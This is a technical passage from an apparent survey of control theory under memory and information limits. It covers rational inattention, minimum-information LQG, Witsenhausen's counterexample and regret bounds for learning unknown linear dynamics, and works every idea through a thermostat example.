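For an occupant with one bit, this means two memory states, such as "warm" and "cold". Ideally, the bit would store whether the Kalman estimate is above or below 20 degrees. Like the light in the previous section, this would leave 36% of the estimate's variance, for an error of 0.5 + 0.36 × 1.39 = 1.00. *On One-Bit Quantization* (2022) calls the share removed, 2/π, the amenability of the distribution. The occupant cannot work out the ideal bit from the previous one and a new reading, so 1.00 is a lower bound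 on the error. Storing only whether the latest reading is above 20 degrees gives an error of 1.10. The best achievable one-bit memory therefore has an error between 1.00 and 1.10, compared with 0.85 under the average cap.

Wen and colleagues replace the hard limit, which applies in every case, with a limit on the average, because the hard limit is difficult to handle mathematically. Kumar and colleagues explain why the difference should hardly matter for large agents. Suppose everything an agent knows were written out in plain English and then compressed as much as possible. By a standard theorem of information theory, if the text is long enough, there is a 99% chance that its compressed length is within 1% of the average. They estimate that far fewer than a trillion characters should be enough for this, and that writing out what an agent the size of a large language model knows might take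 about five trillion.

This is a plausibility argument, as Kumar and colleagues say, and it is about agents with enormous memories. It does not support using the average cap for the one-bit office, where that cap understates the error by 15–23%. The office example is useful for understanding how the formulas work, but not for predicting how a real two-state device would behave.

Computation often limits a real system more than storage does. Kumar and colleagues point out that training a large model costs far more than the disk space to store it. They argue that a limit on computation leads to a limit on information in practice, since a larger network or a larger store of examples takes more computation to update or search. They also note that networks use only a fraction of their storage to hold information from data. A small network trained on the outputs of a large one usually does much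 better than the same network trained on the original data, so its size does not explain the worse result. A model's file size therefore does not give the value of B.

The memory a task needs can be much larger than the amount of information the past holds about the future. In the office example, all the readings so far hold only 0.96 bits about the current temperature, but storing the Kalman estimate exactly would take unlimited memory. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) warns against confusing the two quantities, citing distributions for which recording everything relevant takes exponentially more bits than the past and future share.

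The penalty for updating step by step can also be far larger than in the coupled example. In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) study finite-state machines. Suppose someone has to report every day how many of the last 1,000 days were rainy. Writing the number down takes 10 bits. But to update it, the person has to know whether the day that just dropped out of the 1,000-day window was rainy, which they can't work out from the number alone. Feng and Meng prove that, for a sequence in which each day is a noisy copy of the day one window earlier, keeping the count within a mean squared error of E² takes memory that grows in proportion to n/(1 + E²) + log n, where n is the length of the window. For a fixed error, the memory is therefore proportional to the length of the window. The person can save memory by keeping totals for blocks of days instead of single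 days, but the count is then less accurate.

The results are more encouraging for tracking a hidden quantity. For example, a machine may switch at random between two conditions, with an alarm that goes off often in one and seldom in the other. An agent that rounds off its belief about the machine's condition after every observation can answer any question about future alarms, however far ahead. The memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Old rounding errors fade as new observations come in, just as the old noise in the office shrinks to 0.4 of its size every hour.

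But an agent needs more memory if it has to generate a sequence of future alarms, feeding each one back into its memory. Its small errors add up, so its memory must also grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The agent doesn't need this extra memory if it draws the machine's present condition at random once, according to its belief, and then simulates the machine privately from there. The extra memory is also unnecessary if the permitted error applies to each step rather than to the whole sequence.

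In all these results, memory means only what the agent carries from one step to the next. Feng and Meng treat the update rule as part of the machine's description, so it doesn't count as memory. The weights 0.4 and 0.375 in the office example don't count either, because the occupant can calculate them from the known values of a, q and r. The theory also doesn't cover an occupant who turns the heating unit back on. Such actions would change how much the temperature varies, and therefore how much there is to remember. Wen and colleagues suggest control under a memory limit as future work.

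## Control with limited memory or costly inference

Suppose that an occupant with limited memory turns the heating unit back on. In the standard model, the unit's setting does not affect the occupant's error variance. Under a cap on total information, the error variance is a fixed share of the temperature's own variance, so steering the room towards 20 degrees reduces both. For example, if the sensor is perfect and the occupant can hold one bit about the current temperature, that share is a quarter. The error variance is then 0.47 if the unit stays off and 0.22 if the occupant uses it well.

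An occupant whose only limit is on how much information they take in remembers every earlier setting and gets no such benefit, so separation still holds. Separation breaks down when the agent forgets or is penalized for being certain, and the designer must then find the estimator and the controller together.

### An agent that acts on one signal

Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn (2015), in *Rationally Inattentive Control of Markov Processes*, study an agent with no memory. At each step the agent receives one signal carrying at most R bits of information about the current state, and chooses its action from that signal alone. The designer chooses how the signal depends on the state.

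Let s = 2^(−2R) be the share of the variance that a Gaussian signal leaves, and let the agent respond to its estimate with u = −L x̂. With b = λ = 1, the next deviation has three independent parts: a times the error, (a − L) times the estimate, and the new disturbance. The settled variance v of the state is therefore

v = q / [1 − s a² − (1 − s)(a − L)²]

and the average cost is v [1 + (1 − s)L²].

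A certainty-equivalent agent uses the gain that would be best with perfect sight, whatever the value of s. Minimising the cost over L gives a different rule:

L = ac/(1 + c), with c = 1 + a²c − (1 − s) a²c²/(1 + c)

This is the Riccati equation of the standard controller, except for the factor 1 − s. When information is scarce, c and the gain are both larger. The agent responds more strongly to what it observes because this keeps the state close to its target, where a few bits describe it well.

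Shafieepoorfard and colleagues compare the two rules on a system with a = 0.995 and q = 1, in which deviations hardly fade by themselves. Without any information the cost is 100, and with perfect sight it is 1.61. In between, the formulas give:

| Bits | Best gain | Cost | Certainty-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 8.06 | 0.61 | 8.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.61 | 2.75 |
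| 1 | 0.66 | 1.985 | 0.61 | 1.993 |

Certainty equivalence raises the cost by 9% over the stronger response at a tenth of a bit an hour, and by almost nothing at one bit. In the office the difference is tiny even at half a bit, where certainty equivalence has a cost of 1.208 and the stronger response 1.205, because the central plant already keeps the temperature from drifting. The choice matters much more in the room with the backwards-wired plant, where a = 2. There, certainty equivalence needs 1.09 bits an hour to keep the variance finite, while the stronger response needs only slightly more than 1.

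Shafieepoorfard and colleagues report that the certainty-equivalent rule performs better in their simulations when R is large. That cannot be right for the cost formula above, because the other gain minimizes it exactly at every value of R. At two bits the costs are 1.6871 and 1.6875, so a small numerical error could have reversed their order.

Each of the two rules is the best of all rules, linear or not, that lead to the same long-run distribution of the state. This does not prove that either rule is optimal, because a nonlinear rule that leads to a different distribution might do better. The lower of the two costs is therefore only an upper bound on the best achievable cost.

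### Memory as one more sensor and one more actuator

Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, extend the memoryless problem to noisy sensors and to states with many components. They look for the rule that keeps the cost below a target while its actions carry the least information about the latest reading. One can also read this as a price per unit of information. For each independent combination of the state's components, the agent compares that price with

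λᵢ = (variance of the estimate) × (harm done by an error in it)

The agent ignores every combination whose λᵢ is below the price. For the others, it keeps a share 1 − price/λᵢ of the estimate's variance and replaces the rest with noise. This is reverse water-filling again, except that the λᵢ now depend on the agent's actions. The designer has to alternate between solving the filter's equations and the controller's equations until both solutions stop changing.

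In the office, an occupant with the ordinary thermometer and no memory ignores the thermometer when each bit of information adds more than about 2.2 units to the loss. As the penalty falls below that level, the occupant begins to respond, weakly at first.

Earlier researchers had proposed two solutions for the scalar case with a perfect sensor, and Fox and Tishby also conclude that one of them is never optimal. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the certainty-equivalent gain never does better than the adjusted one.

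In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II* (2016), Fox and Tishby add a memory by means of a neat trick. They treat the notepad as part of the world. Reading it is one more observation, and writing on it is one more action. In the office, the enlarged state is the pair (x, m), where m is the number on the notepad. The enlarged observation is (y, m) and the enlarged action is (u, next m). The notepad has no noise, no dynamics of its own and no effect on comfort, so the enlarged model has the matrices

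A = diag(0.8, 0), B = diag(1, 1), Q = diag(0.68, 0), R = diag(1, 0)

with weights diag(1, 0) on both discomfort and effort. This is a memoryless problem, so the equations from the first paper apply to it directly. The solution shows that the notepad needs to hold only the agent's best estimate of the state, with one number per component.

The measure here is the information that the old note and the new reading together contribute to the new note. It is slightly stricter than the cap that Wen and colleagues use, because it also includes old noise that the agent copies forward. By this measure, the occupant from the previous section, who held exactly one bit about the readings, uses 1.13 bits.

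Fox and Tishby test the method on two masses joined to each other and to the walls by springs and dampers. The state has four components, a position and a velocity for each mass. The sensors report only the positions, and the agent can push each mass. They solve the problem for a range of information prices and compare how many combinations of the four components the agent follows:

- Without memory, the agent starts to follow one combination at a certain price and a second at a lower one. It never follows more, because it has only two sensors and two ways to push.
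- With memory, it goes through four such changes as the price falls and ends up following all four combinations.

Two of the four changes involve memory, and they are abrupt. When the price falls below a critical value, the agent switches from following one combination to following two, which does better overall, with a much lower cost and a much higher information rate. A plausible reason is that writing to memory helps only if the agent also keeps the memory up to date and acts on it later, so using memory only slightly isn't worthwhile.

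The abrupt changes also make the best strategy harder to compute, because near a critical price both strategies satisfy the optimality equations and the algorithm can settle on the worse one. Fox and Tishby compare this to phase changes in physics, where a material can stay for a time in a state that is no longer the most stable. They speed up each search by starting from the solution for a slightly higher information budget, but they describe the result only as a suspected optimum.

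Both papers assume linear rules with Gaussian noise. Fox and Tishby say that such rules are not always optimal for control with limited memory, and they leave open when these rules would be optimal here.

### A price on confidence

An agent might have plenty of memory and still find it expensive to work out a precise estimate. Olivos Castillo and colleagues have the brain in mind, where nerve cells use energy for every signal they send. They add a charge for information to the usual cost:

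x² + u² + n [ I(x; y) + I(x; x̂) ]

where n is the price per bit. The sum in brackets is a lower bound on the number of nerve signals needed to represent the reading and the estimate, provided that the estimate has as little bias as possible. The agent can save bits by running its filter with wrong values of a, q and r. It does not have to believe these values. The optimisation uses the true constants to work out what each wrong filter would cost, and picks the most economical one together with a control gain to match.

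They assume that the action is a linear function of the estimate and that the filter mixes its old estimate with the new reading in fixed proportions. For one quantity, every such agent follows a rule of the form

u(t) = Γ u(t−1) + Ψ y(t)

so the designer has only two numbers to choose. Applied to the office at a price of one unit of loss per bit, the problem has two best solutions, which Olivos Castillo and colleagues call sceptical and naive:

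| | Standard agent | Sceptical agent | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on last action, Γ | 0.17 | 0.55 | −0.38 |
| Weight on new reading, Ψ | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Assumed value of a | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.13 |
| Control gain on the estimate | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Discomfort plus effort | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Bits | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Total loss | 2.25 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

The two new agents tie because an agent can be less accurate than the Kalman filter by a given amount in two ways, by relying too much or too little on its old estimate. The sceptical agent relies on it too much, acting as if deviations grew by 44% an hour on their own, when they really shrink by 20%. The naive agent relies on it too little, acting as if the old deviation had shrunk to zero and then slightly reversed. Fixing the variances of x and u and their covariance leaves one linear and one quadratic equation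 for Γ and Ψ. These have two solutions, which coincide when the filter is the Kalman filter.

The two agents behave differently even though they incur the same loss. Suppose an open door warms the room by one degree. Over the next four hours, the sceptical occupant sets the unit on average to −0.21, −0.24, −0.18 and −0.10. These settings change smoothly but overshoot, leaving the room 0.09 degrees too cold. The naive occupant's settings are −0.26, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.03, a sharp reaction followed by small, uneven adjustments. An observer who saw only one occupant could easily mistake the behaviour for a misunderstanding of the room's physics.

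Both use a stronger control gain than the standard agent, partly to make up for poorer estimates and partly because a room that stays near 20 degrees takes fewer bits to track. When the penalty per bit is below about 0.63, only the second reason applies, because the occupant keeps the Kalman filter unchanged and saves bits only through the stronger gain. Above 0.63, the occupant switches to a less accurate filter, and there are two best solutions instead of one.

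This is one of the phase transitions that Olivos Castillo and colleagues find. They get four regimes when they vary how unstable the world is. In very unstable worlds the agent uses the optimal filter, since errors would grow quickly. In sufficiently stable ones it ignores its readings and lets the deviations die away. In between, it may rely entirely on the latest reading or use a compromise filter. When the world has three independent directions that differ in stability, and the readings are equally good in all of them, the agent ignores the stable direction and estimates the most unstable one optimally. When there are several action variables, the two solutions become an infinite family of solutions that are related by rotations and have exactly the same loss.

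They also try the method on an unstable system, a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The agent sees noisy versions of all four and can only push the cart. The penalties on the cart's position and speed are 100,000 times smaller than those on the pendulum's angle and angular speed. As the theory predicts for a single action variable, there are two equally good strategies, one with rapid corrections and one with smoother, anticipatory ones. Both produce more movement than the standard LQG controller. They also reduce variation in the cart's position more noticeably than variation in the other three components. The task hardly penalises variation in the cart's position, so the agent reduces it mainly to save information.

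The pendulum test supports the scalar results less strongly than it may seem, because Olivos Castillo and colleagues replace the pendulum's equations with a linear approximation around the upright position and search numerically for solutions among linear rules only. In the office, the method reduces the total loss by only about 2%, so the two odd filters are interesting mainly as an explanation of behaviour that looks irrational.

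### Witsenhausen's problem

The policies in all three models are linear. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave a very small problem in which linear policies do much worse than nonlinear ones. The problem is usually described as having two controllers that cannot communicate, but it can equally well be described as having one forgetful agent.

In the morning, a caretaker sees exactly how far a room's temperature is from 20 degrees. This deviation, x₀, is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 5 degrees. The caretaker can change it to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, with a penalty of k²u₁², where k = 0.2. By noon, the caretaker has forgotten the morning and has only a noisy thermometer reading y = x₁ + v, where v has variance 1. The caretaker then makes a second change, which has no penalty of its own, and incurs a penalty equal to the square of the remaining deviation. Nothing else affects the temperature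 between the two changes.

A caretaker who remembered the morning's deviation could leave the room alone at first and cancel the deviation at noon, when changes carry no penalty. This plan would incur no loss, so all the loss in the problem comes from forgetting.

Consider linear rules first. Suppose that the morning action leaves a fraction f of the deviation, so x₁ = f x₀, with variance 25f². The best noon estimate is then the linear one from the single-reading calculation, with an error variance of 25f²/(25f² + 1). The total is

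0.04 × 25 (1 − f)² + 25f²/(25f² + 1) = (1 − f)² + f²/(f² + 0.04)

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − f)(f² + 0.04)² = 0.04 f. Any f with f² + 0.04 = f solves this, because both sides are then equal to f²(1 − f). The two solutions are f = 0.958 and f = 0.042. At either one, the second term of the cost is f²/f = f, so the total is

(1 − f)² + f = 1 − f + f² = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96

*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that these two points are the global minima among linear rules. One removes about 4% of the deviation in the morning, and the other removes all but 4%. Neither improves much on doing nothing in the morning, which has a cost of 25/26, or about 0.962.

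Now suppose that the caretaker moves the room to +5 degrees if it starts out too warm and to −5 if it starts out too cold. The morning cost is

0.04 E[(5 − |x₀|)²] = 0.04 (25 − 10 E|x₀| + 25)

For a Gaussian, E|x₀| = σ√(2/π) = 3.99, so this comes to 0.404. At noon the caretaker only has to decide whether the room is at +5 or −5. A mistake requires a thermometer error of more than 5 degrees in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million times. Such mistakes add about 0.00002 to the expected cost. Lu and Li (2026) give the total as 0.40425 in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

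This is less than half the cost of the best linear rule. The caretaker uses the morning action to send a message to a later, forgetful self. One temperature means the room was too warm and the other means it was not, and the two are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise in the thermometer. Control theorists call this signalling. A linear rule cannot do it well because it produces a continuous range of temperatures, and the noise makes neighbouring ones hard to distinguish.

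Better codes use more temperatures. Suppose that the morning rule is a staircase, which moves the room to the nearest of seven levels: 0, ±6.5, ±13 and ±19.5 degrees. Because there are more levels, the caretaker never has to move the room far, but they are closer together and so easier to confuse:

| Morning rule | Morning effort | Error at noon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
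| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to ±5 | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Move to ±4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Seven flat steps | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Computer searches have found rules with slightly lower cost. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, reached a cost of 0.16692, the lowest known at the time.

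### Has anyone found the optimum?

No one has found the optimal rule for k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Zhu and Başar (November 2026) say that no closed-form solution is known even for the original two-stage problem. No one has proved that 0.167 is close to the lowest possible cost either. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) derives lower bounds and shows that staircase rules come within a constant factor of the optimum, but the factor is large. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), the lowest known cost was 12.5 times the proven lower bound. Numerical searches give better evidence that 0.167 is nearly optimal. The lowest known cost was still about 0.167 in 2016, four years after the result of Kron and colleagues, and a search by Lu and Li in 2026 reached a higher cost, 0.174.

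Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, found numerically that linear rules are best for some parameter values and nonlinear rules for others. In October 2026, Lu and Li proved exactly when a linear rule is optimal. If σ is at most half the standard deviation of the thermometer's noise, a linear rule is optimal for every k. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k is at least a critical value, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. For σ = 5 the critical value is 1.98, so the penalty k² on morning effort would have to be about 98 times as high as in Witsenhausen's example for a linear rule to be optimal.

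Below the critical value, they prove that the optimal morning rule has no simple formula. As the deviation gets larger, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps swinging between two different limits. This rules out any function made of finitely many pieces built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, as well as finite neural networks with the usual activation functions. The theorem covers only exact formulas and does not limit how close a simple rule's cost can come to the optimum. It explains why nearly six decades of work have produced better staircase rules but no exact solution.

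### When linear rules are guaranteed to be best

Lu and Li trace the general condition that makes linear rules optimal to Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu, who published it in 1972. It covers problems in which several decisions share one quadratic cost, the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Linear rules are optimal if, whenever one decision affects what a later decision maker observes, the later decision maker also knows everything the earlier one knew. Ho and Chu called such information partially nested.

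The standard LQG agent meets this condition because it remembers all its readings. Witsenhausen's caretaker violates it because the morning action changes the noon reading and the caretaker no longer knows x₀ at noon. The condition guarantees that linear rules are optimal, but they can also be optimal without it, as when σ is small or k is large. In 1987, Rajesh Bansal and Tamer Başar found that linear rules are also optimal in problems like Witsenhausen's if the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product because the noon action has to cancel what the morning action left behind.

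Agents that both act and forget generally violate the condition, including the memoryless agent of Shafieepoorfard and colleagues and the agents of Fox and Tishby. The agent of Olivos Castillo and colleagues carries forward only one number per component, which summarises the past incompletely when the filter is deliberately wrong. The tracking agent of Wen and colleagues does not have this problem because its outputs do not affect the world, so it cannot use them to store information there. An agent that both acts and forgets could use the state of the world as extra memory by pushing it towards a few well-separated values. None of the three models with control allows for this.

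How much controllers with limited memory lose by using linear rules is unknown, but there is evidence that the loss is not always zero. Zhu and Başar cite a 2011 result by Gabriel Lipsa and Nuno Martins for a memoryless controller of a single quantity. If the problem lasts long enough, a rule with only two possible outputs can beat the best linear rule. But new disturbances at every step blur any message the controller leaves in the state, and Witsenhausen's problem has no such disturbances. Its large gap between linear and nonlinear rules may therefore overstate what a controller with limited memory could gain from a nonlinear rule.

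Zhu and Başar also study a caretaker who forgets twice. This caretaker sees x₀ exactly, makes a change, and later has only a noisy reading from which to make another change. A final, free change follows, based on a second noisy reading. The caretaker pays for effort in the first two changes and for the deviation that remains at the end. With σ = 5, k = 0.2 and both noise variances equal to 1, their numerical search among linear rules finds three separate local optima:

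- The caretaker cancels almost the whole deviation at the start, at a total cost of 0.958.
- The caretaker does almost nothing until the end, also at a cost of 0.958.
- The caretaker removes about half of the deviation at the start and then counteracts 75% of the middle reading, at a cost of 0.901.

In the third plan, the middle action serves as a relay by making the last reading easier to interpret. This plan is the best of the three only when the starting variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range it is best to cancel at the start, and above it to wait. The best linear plan therefore changes abruptly at each limit, much as Fox and Tishby's agent with a memory does. When the starting variance is very large, Zhu and Başar prove that linear signalling gains almost nothing over waiting until the end, however many stages there are.

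## Agents that do not know the dynamics

The occupants so far have all known how the room behaves. Now suppose that the occupant does not know a, the share of a deviation that remains after an hour, or b, the number of degrees that one notch adds. The thermometer is perfect, which separates this problem from estimating the temperature. The occupant can fit a and b to the record by least squares, compute the best gain for the fitted values, use it, and repeat as more readings come in. This plan applies certainty equivalence to the model instead of the temperature, and it can fail because good control produces uninformative readings.

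### How good control hides the dynamics

When the occupant uses the best gain, u = −0.46x, the room follows

x(t+1) = (a − 0.46b) x(t) + w(t)

The readings depend on a and b only through a − 0.46b, which is 0.34. However long the record, the occupant cannot tell the true pair from others with the same difference, and those other pairs call for different gains:

| a | b | a − 0.46b | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
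| 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 1.03 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

An occupant who believed the first row would switch to a gain of 0.28, expect 43% of each deviation to remain after an hour and soon find that 52% did. But some wrong beliefs lead to correct predictions. Suppose the occupant believes that a = 0.63 and b = 0.5. The best gain for this belief is 0.33, and the occupant expects 47% of a deviation to remain. In the real room 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47 of it remains too, so the occupant has no reason to change anything. The gain is too small, and the mistake adds 0.035 to the cost every hour, indefinitely. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why a learner that always uses the best gain for its current estimates can fail.

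A learning agent's *regret* is its cost minus the cost of an agent that knew the dynamics from the start. The stuck occupant's regret grows in proportion to time and reaches about 350 after 10,000 hours. If a learner eventually behaves optimally, its regret grows more slowly than time, and most of the theory is about how fast it grows.

### The square-root law

The occupant can escape by adding a small random push e(t) to each setting. With a gain L̂ computed from the current estimates, the room then follows

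x(t+1) = (a − bL̂) x(t) + b e(t) + w(t)

Because the push is independent of the temperature, the occupant can estimate b from how the room responds to it. The variance of that estimate is roughly q divided by the sum of the push variances so far. Actions now have a dual effect because they both change the temperature and help the occupant learn b. Exploring can therefore be worthwhile.

Two costs follow from the formula derived for the known room, in which any departure from the best action costs (λ + b²c) times its square, or 2.37 times its square here. If s(t) is the variance of the push, the extra cost in an hour is

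2.37 [ s(t) + (L̂ − L)² × 0.77 ]

where 0.77 is the variance of the temperature. The gain error enters squared, because at the best gain a small change in either direction makes no first-order difference. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, cites a similar bound for the full LQG problem, where the cost of a slightly wrong model is at most proportional to the square of the model error.

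If the variance of the push shrinks as t^(−p), the pushes add a total loss proportional to T^(1−p) over T hours. Information about b grows as t^(1−p), so the squared gain error shrinks as t^(−(1−p)) and adds a total loss proportional to T^p. Larger pushes waste more effort but correct the gain sooner. When p = ½, both totals are proportional to √T.

In the office example, the best gain changes by about 0.195 for each unit of b along the line of pairs that the readings cannot separate. If the push variance is k/√t, then over T hours the pushes add 4.74k√T to the regret and the remaining gain error adds 0.047√T/k. The best k is about 0.1, which makes the regret about 0.94√T. After 10,000 hours that is 94, or 1% of the unavoidable cost of 9,300. By then the random pushes are typically about 0.03 notches, and the occupant controls the room almost perfectly even though the estimate of b, the strength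 of the unit, is still off by about 0.18. The figures are rough for the early hours, when the errors are too large for this approximation.

Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that when both matrices are unknown, no method can improve on the square-root rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors (recounted in Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026, *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*).

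Random pushes are wasteful in larger systems, because they also probe directions that ordinary control already explores. An older approach, optimism, means acting as if the most favourable plausible model were true. Its first version, from 2011, reached the square-root rate but was too hard to compute. Bartos and colleagues get the same effect by changing the cost. They keep a matrix of how much data the agent has in each direction of the state and action, and lower the cost of the least-explored directions by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. The result is usually still an ordinary LQR problem (the linear-quadratic regulator, the control half of LQG, with the state seen exactly). In the office, this change would lower the cost of settings off the usual line u = −0.46x, so the occupant would explore by changing the gain instead of moving the dial at random. Their proof gives regret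 proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. It assumes Gaussian noise and an initial guess good enough that one gain stabilises every plausible model.

### When ordinary control is informative enough

If the unit's manual gives b = 1, only a is unknown, and the occupant can estimate it from the visible 0.34 without pushes. The variance of the estimate falls as 1/t, and so does the hourly cost of the gain error. Regret, the sum of these hourly costs, therefore grows only as ln T. In the office it is about 0.85 ln T, or 8 after 10,000 hours instead of 94.

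*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives the general condition for this faster rate. A change in the model is invisible if it leaves the system's behaviour unchanged under the optimal gain. Controller identifiability holds if, to first order, no invisible change alters the optimal gain. An agent in such a system may never learn the whole model, but the part it cannot learn does not matter for control. The office with both constants unknown does not meet this condition, because the optimal gain changes by 0.195 per unit of b along the line of invisible changes.

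Liu's theorem is about agents that see the state exactly and know a nominal model close to the true one. The unknown matrices depend linearly on some unknown parameters, every action has a positive cost, and the noise is independent from step to step with a fixed distribution, which need not be Gaussian. Regret here means the worst case over all models within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of the nominal one, under the best possible policy. There are three possible rates:

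- bounded regret, if the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction
- regret proportional to log T, if the gain changes in some directions but controller identifiability holds
- regret proportional to √T, if controller identifiability fails

The lower bounds also need a reasonably smooth noise density. The distance T^(−1/4) is the size of the gain error of an agent that ignores its data and keeps the nominal gain. That agent's squared error adds up to T × T^(−1/2) = √T, so when controller identifiability fails, no learner improves on its rate.

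The proof of the √T lower bound starts by bounding the information that an agent with regret R can gather. The agent learns about an invisible direction only by departing from the nominal gain. Departures from the optimal gain add to regret, and the optimal gain lies within T^(−1/4) of the nominal one, so the total information is at most proportional to R + √T. The squared gain error is therefore at least proportional to 1/(R + √T), and over T steps it adds regret at least proportional to T/(R + √T). Since R must be at least this large, it is at least of order √T.

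Liu gives a pair of examples that differ only in where the invisible change occurs. A single action u steers a quantity x, which follows x(t+1) = 0.6x + u plus noise, and the optimal rule is u = −0.3x. A second quantity is pure noise in the nominal model. In the harmless case, s(0.3x + u) is added to the second quantity, with s unknown. The optimal rule makes the bracket zero, so s never affects the readings, and the same rule stays optimal whatever s is. In the harmful case, the same term is added to x itself. The bracket is still zero under the optimal rule, but the action now has a stronger or weaker effect than the agent thinks, and the best gain changes by 0.15 per unit of s.

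Harmless cases are rare. Liu proves that if the state matrix A is invertible, controller identifiability requires that the agent, while controlling optimally, can identify every unknown parameter that affects the dynamics. The theorem does not cover the harmless example only because the second quantity there does not depend on its previous value, so A is not invertible. For invertible A, Liu also extends the logarithmic rate from shrinking neighbourhoods to small fixed ones.

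### When effort is free

Identifiability also depends on the agent's objective. If effort is not penalized (λ = 0), the best occupant cancels the whole predicted deviation with the gain a/b, which is 0.8. From the readings, the occupant then learns only that a − 0.8b = 0, so every pair (a, b) with that ratio fits, such as (0.8, 1) and (1.6, 2). The occupant never learns a or b separately and does not need to, because the best gain depends only on their ratio.

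Vignola and colleagues extend controller identifiability to problems in which some or all actions are free. They prove that certainty equivalence has an expected regret of at most order log² T when this condition holds. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the state exactly, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance, that every deviation has a cost and that every free action affects the state. The agent must also start with a gain that stabilises the system and rough bounds on the system's parameters. It explores at random for a time proportional to log T, then plays the best gain for its latest estimates. It returns to the initial gain if an estimate looks unreasonable, because even a rare unstable run could dominate the average regret. Vignola and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret of order √T for a family of models around one where the condition fails, and this bound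 holds even when all actions are free.

When actions have no cost, the agent only has to know in which directions its actions can push the state, not how hard. Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole, a system with fewer actions than state components.

The constant in front of √T shrinks smoothly as λ approaches 0, where the growth changes from √T to log² T. The calculation that gave 0.94√T for λ = 1 gives 0.14√T for λ = 0.1. Over any realistic horizon, an occupant with a very small effort penalty barely needs to explore.

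### When the readings are noisy

With the ordinary thermometer, the occupant has to learn the filter as well as the gain. In the paper on expected minimax regret, dated 1 November 2026, Liu classifies how fast regret must grow in such partially observed systems. The agent knows a bounded set of candidate models whose matrices depend linearly on unknown parameters. The noise is Gaussian, with unknown variances between known positive bounds, and each model has a controller that stabilises it. All state components and all actions have a cost. Regret is again measured against an agent that knows the model but has equally noisy readings, and it is the worst case over the set.

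For any two models, let g be the squared difference between their optimal control rules. The agent can tell the models apart in two ways: from the statistics of its prediction errors under ordinary control, which differ by d, and from the response to deliberate probes, which differs by b. The total is

I = d + g b

where g multiplies b because probing with a variance much above g would cost more than using the wrong rule. The classification depends on how fast I vanishes as the two rules become similar. If I is always at least a constant times g^ρ, with ρ as small as possible, then probes of variance s can settle differences of size s once T s^ρ is about 1. That makes s about T^(−1/ρ), and the total cost T s is T^(1−1/ρ). With ρ = 2 this is the square-root law.

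| Growth of regret | When | Liu's example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | One rule is best for every model | The state keeps nothing of its past, so the best action is always zero |
| log T | ρ = 1 | The sign of a parameter is unknown, but only its square matters |
| T^(1−1/ρ) | ρ is greater than 1 | Regret grows as the cube root of T |
| T | Two models need different rules but produce identical readings | A parameter affects only a quantity that the agent pays for and never measures |

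In the cube-root example, the agent must cancel the effect of a disturbance that it measures with noise, without knowing exactly how large that effect is or how strong its action is. The measurement errors pass through the control rule and vary the actions, which lets the agent learn without deliberate experiments. This variation fades only where the best action is close to zero, which is why regret grows more slowly than √T but faster than log T.

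Liu proves that the exponent is always a fraction, and that a computer can find it in finitely many steps before the agent collects any data, provided the model's numbers are given exactly. If the cost depends only on the readings and actions, with fixed positive weights, regret never grows faster than √T. This bound covers the office, because thermometer noise adds the same amount to the expected squared reading whatever the occupant does. The rates describe growth over long horizons, and their constants could be large.

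### Fragile controllers

The constant depends on how much damage a small modelling error does, which in some systems is a lot. Engineers describe this with a *stability margin*, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. The office has wide margins. With a perfect thermometer and a gain of 0.46, the temperature would start to swing out of control only if the unit were 3.9 times as strong as the occupant thought. With the ordinary thermometer, the unit would have to be 9.1 times as strong, because the filter makes the occupant react less to each reading.

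Margins like these are not guaranteed. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be arbitrarily fragile, even though the continuous-time controller that sees the whole state always has a good margin. The LQG controller is optimal for the model as written, so the LQG cost does not reveal this fragility.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, work out what this does to learning. An experimenter collects N independent runs from an unknown system, and any algorithm at all turns the data into a linear controller. Their lower bound on the expected excess cost, in the worst case near the true system, is

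tr(H F⁻¹) / (4N)

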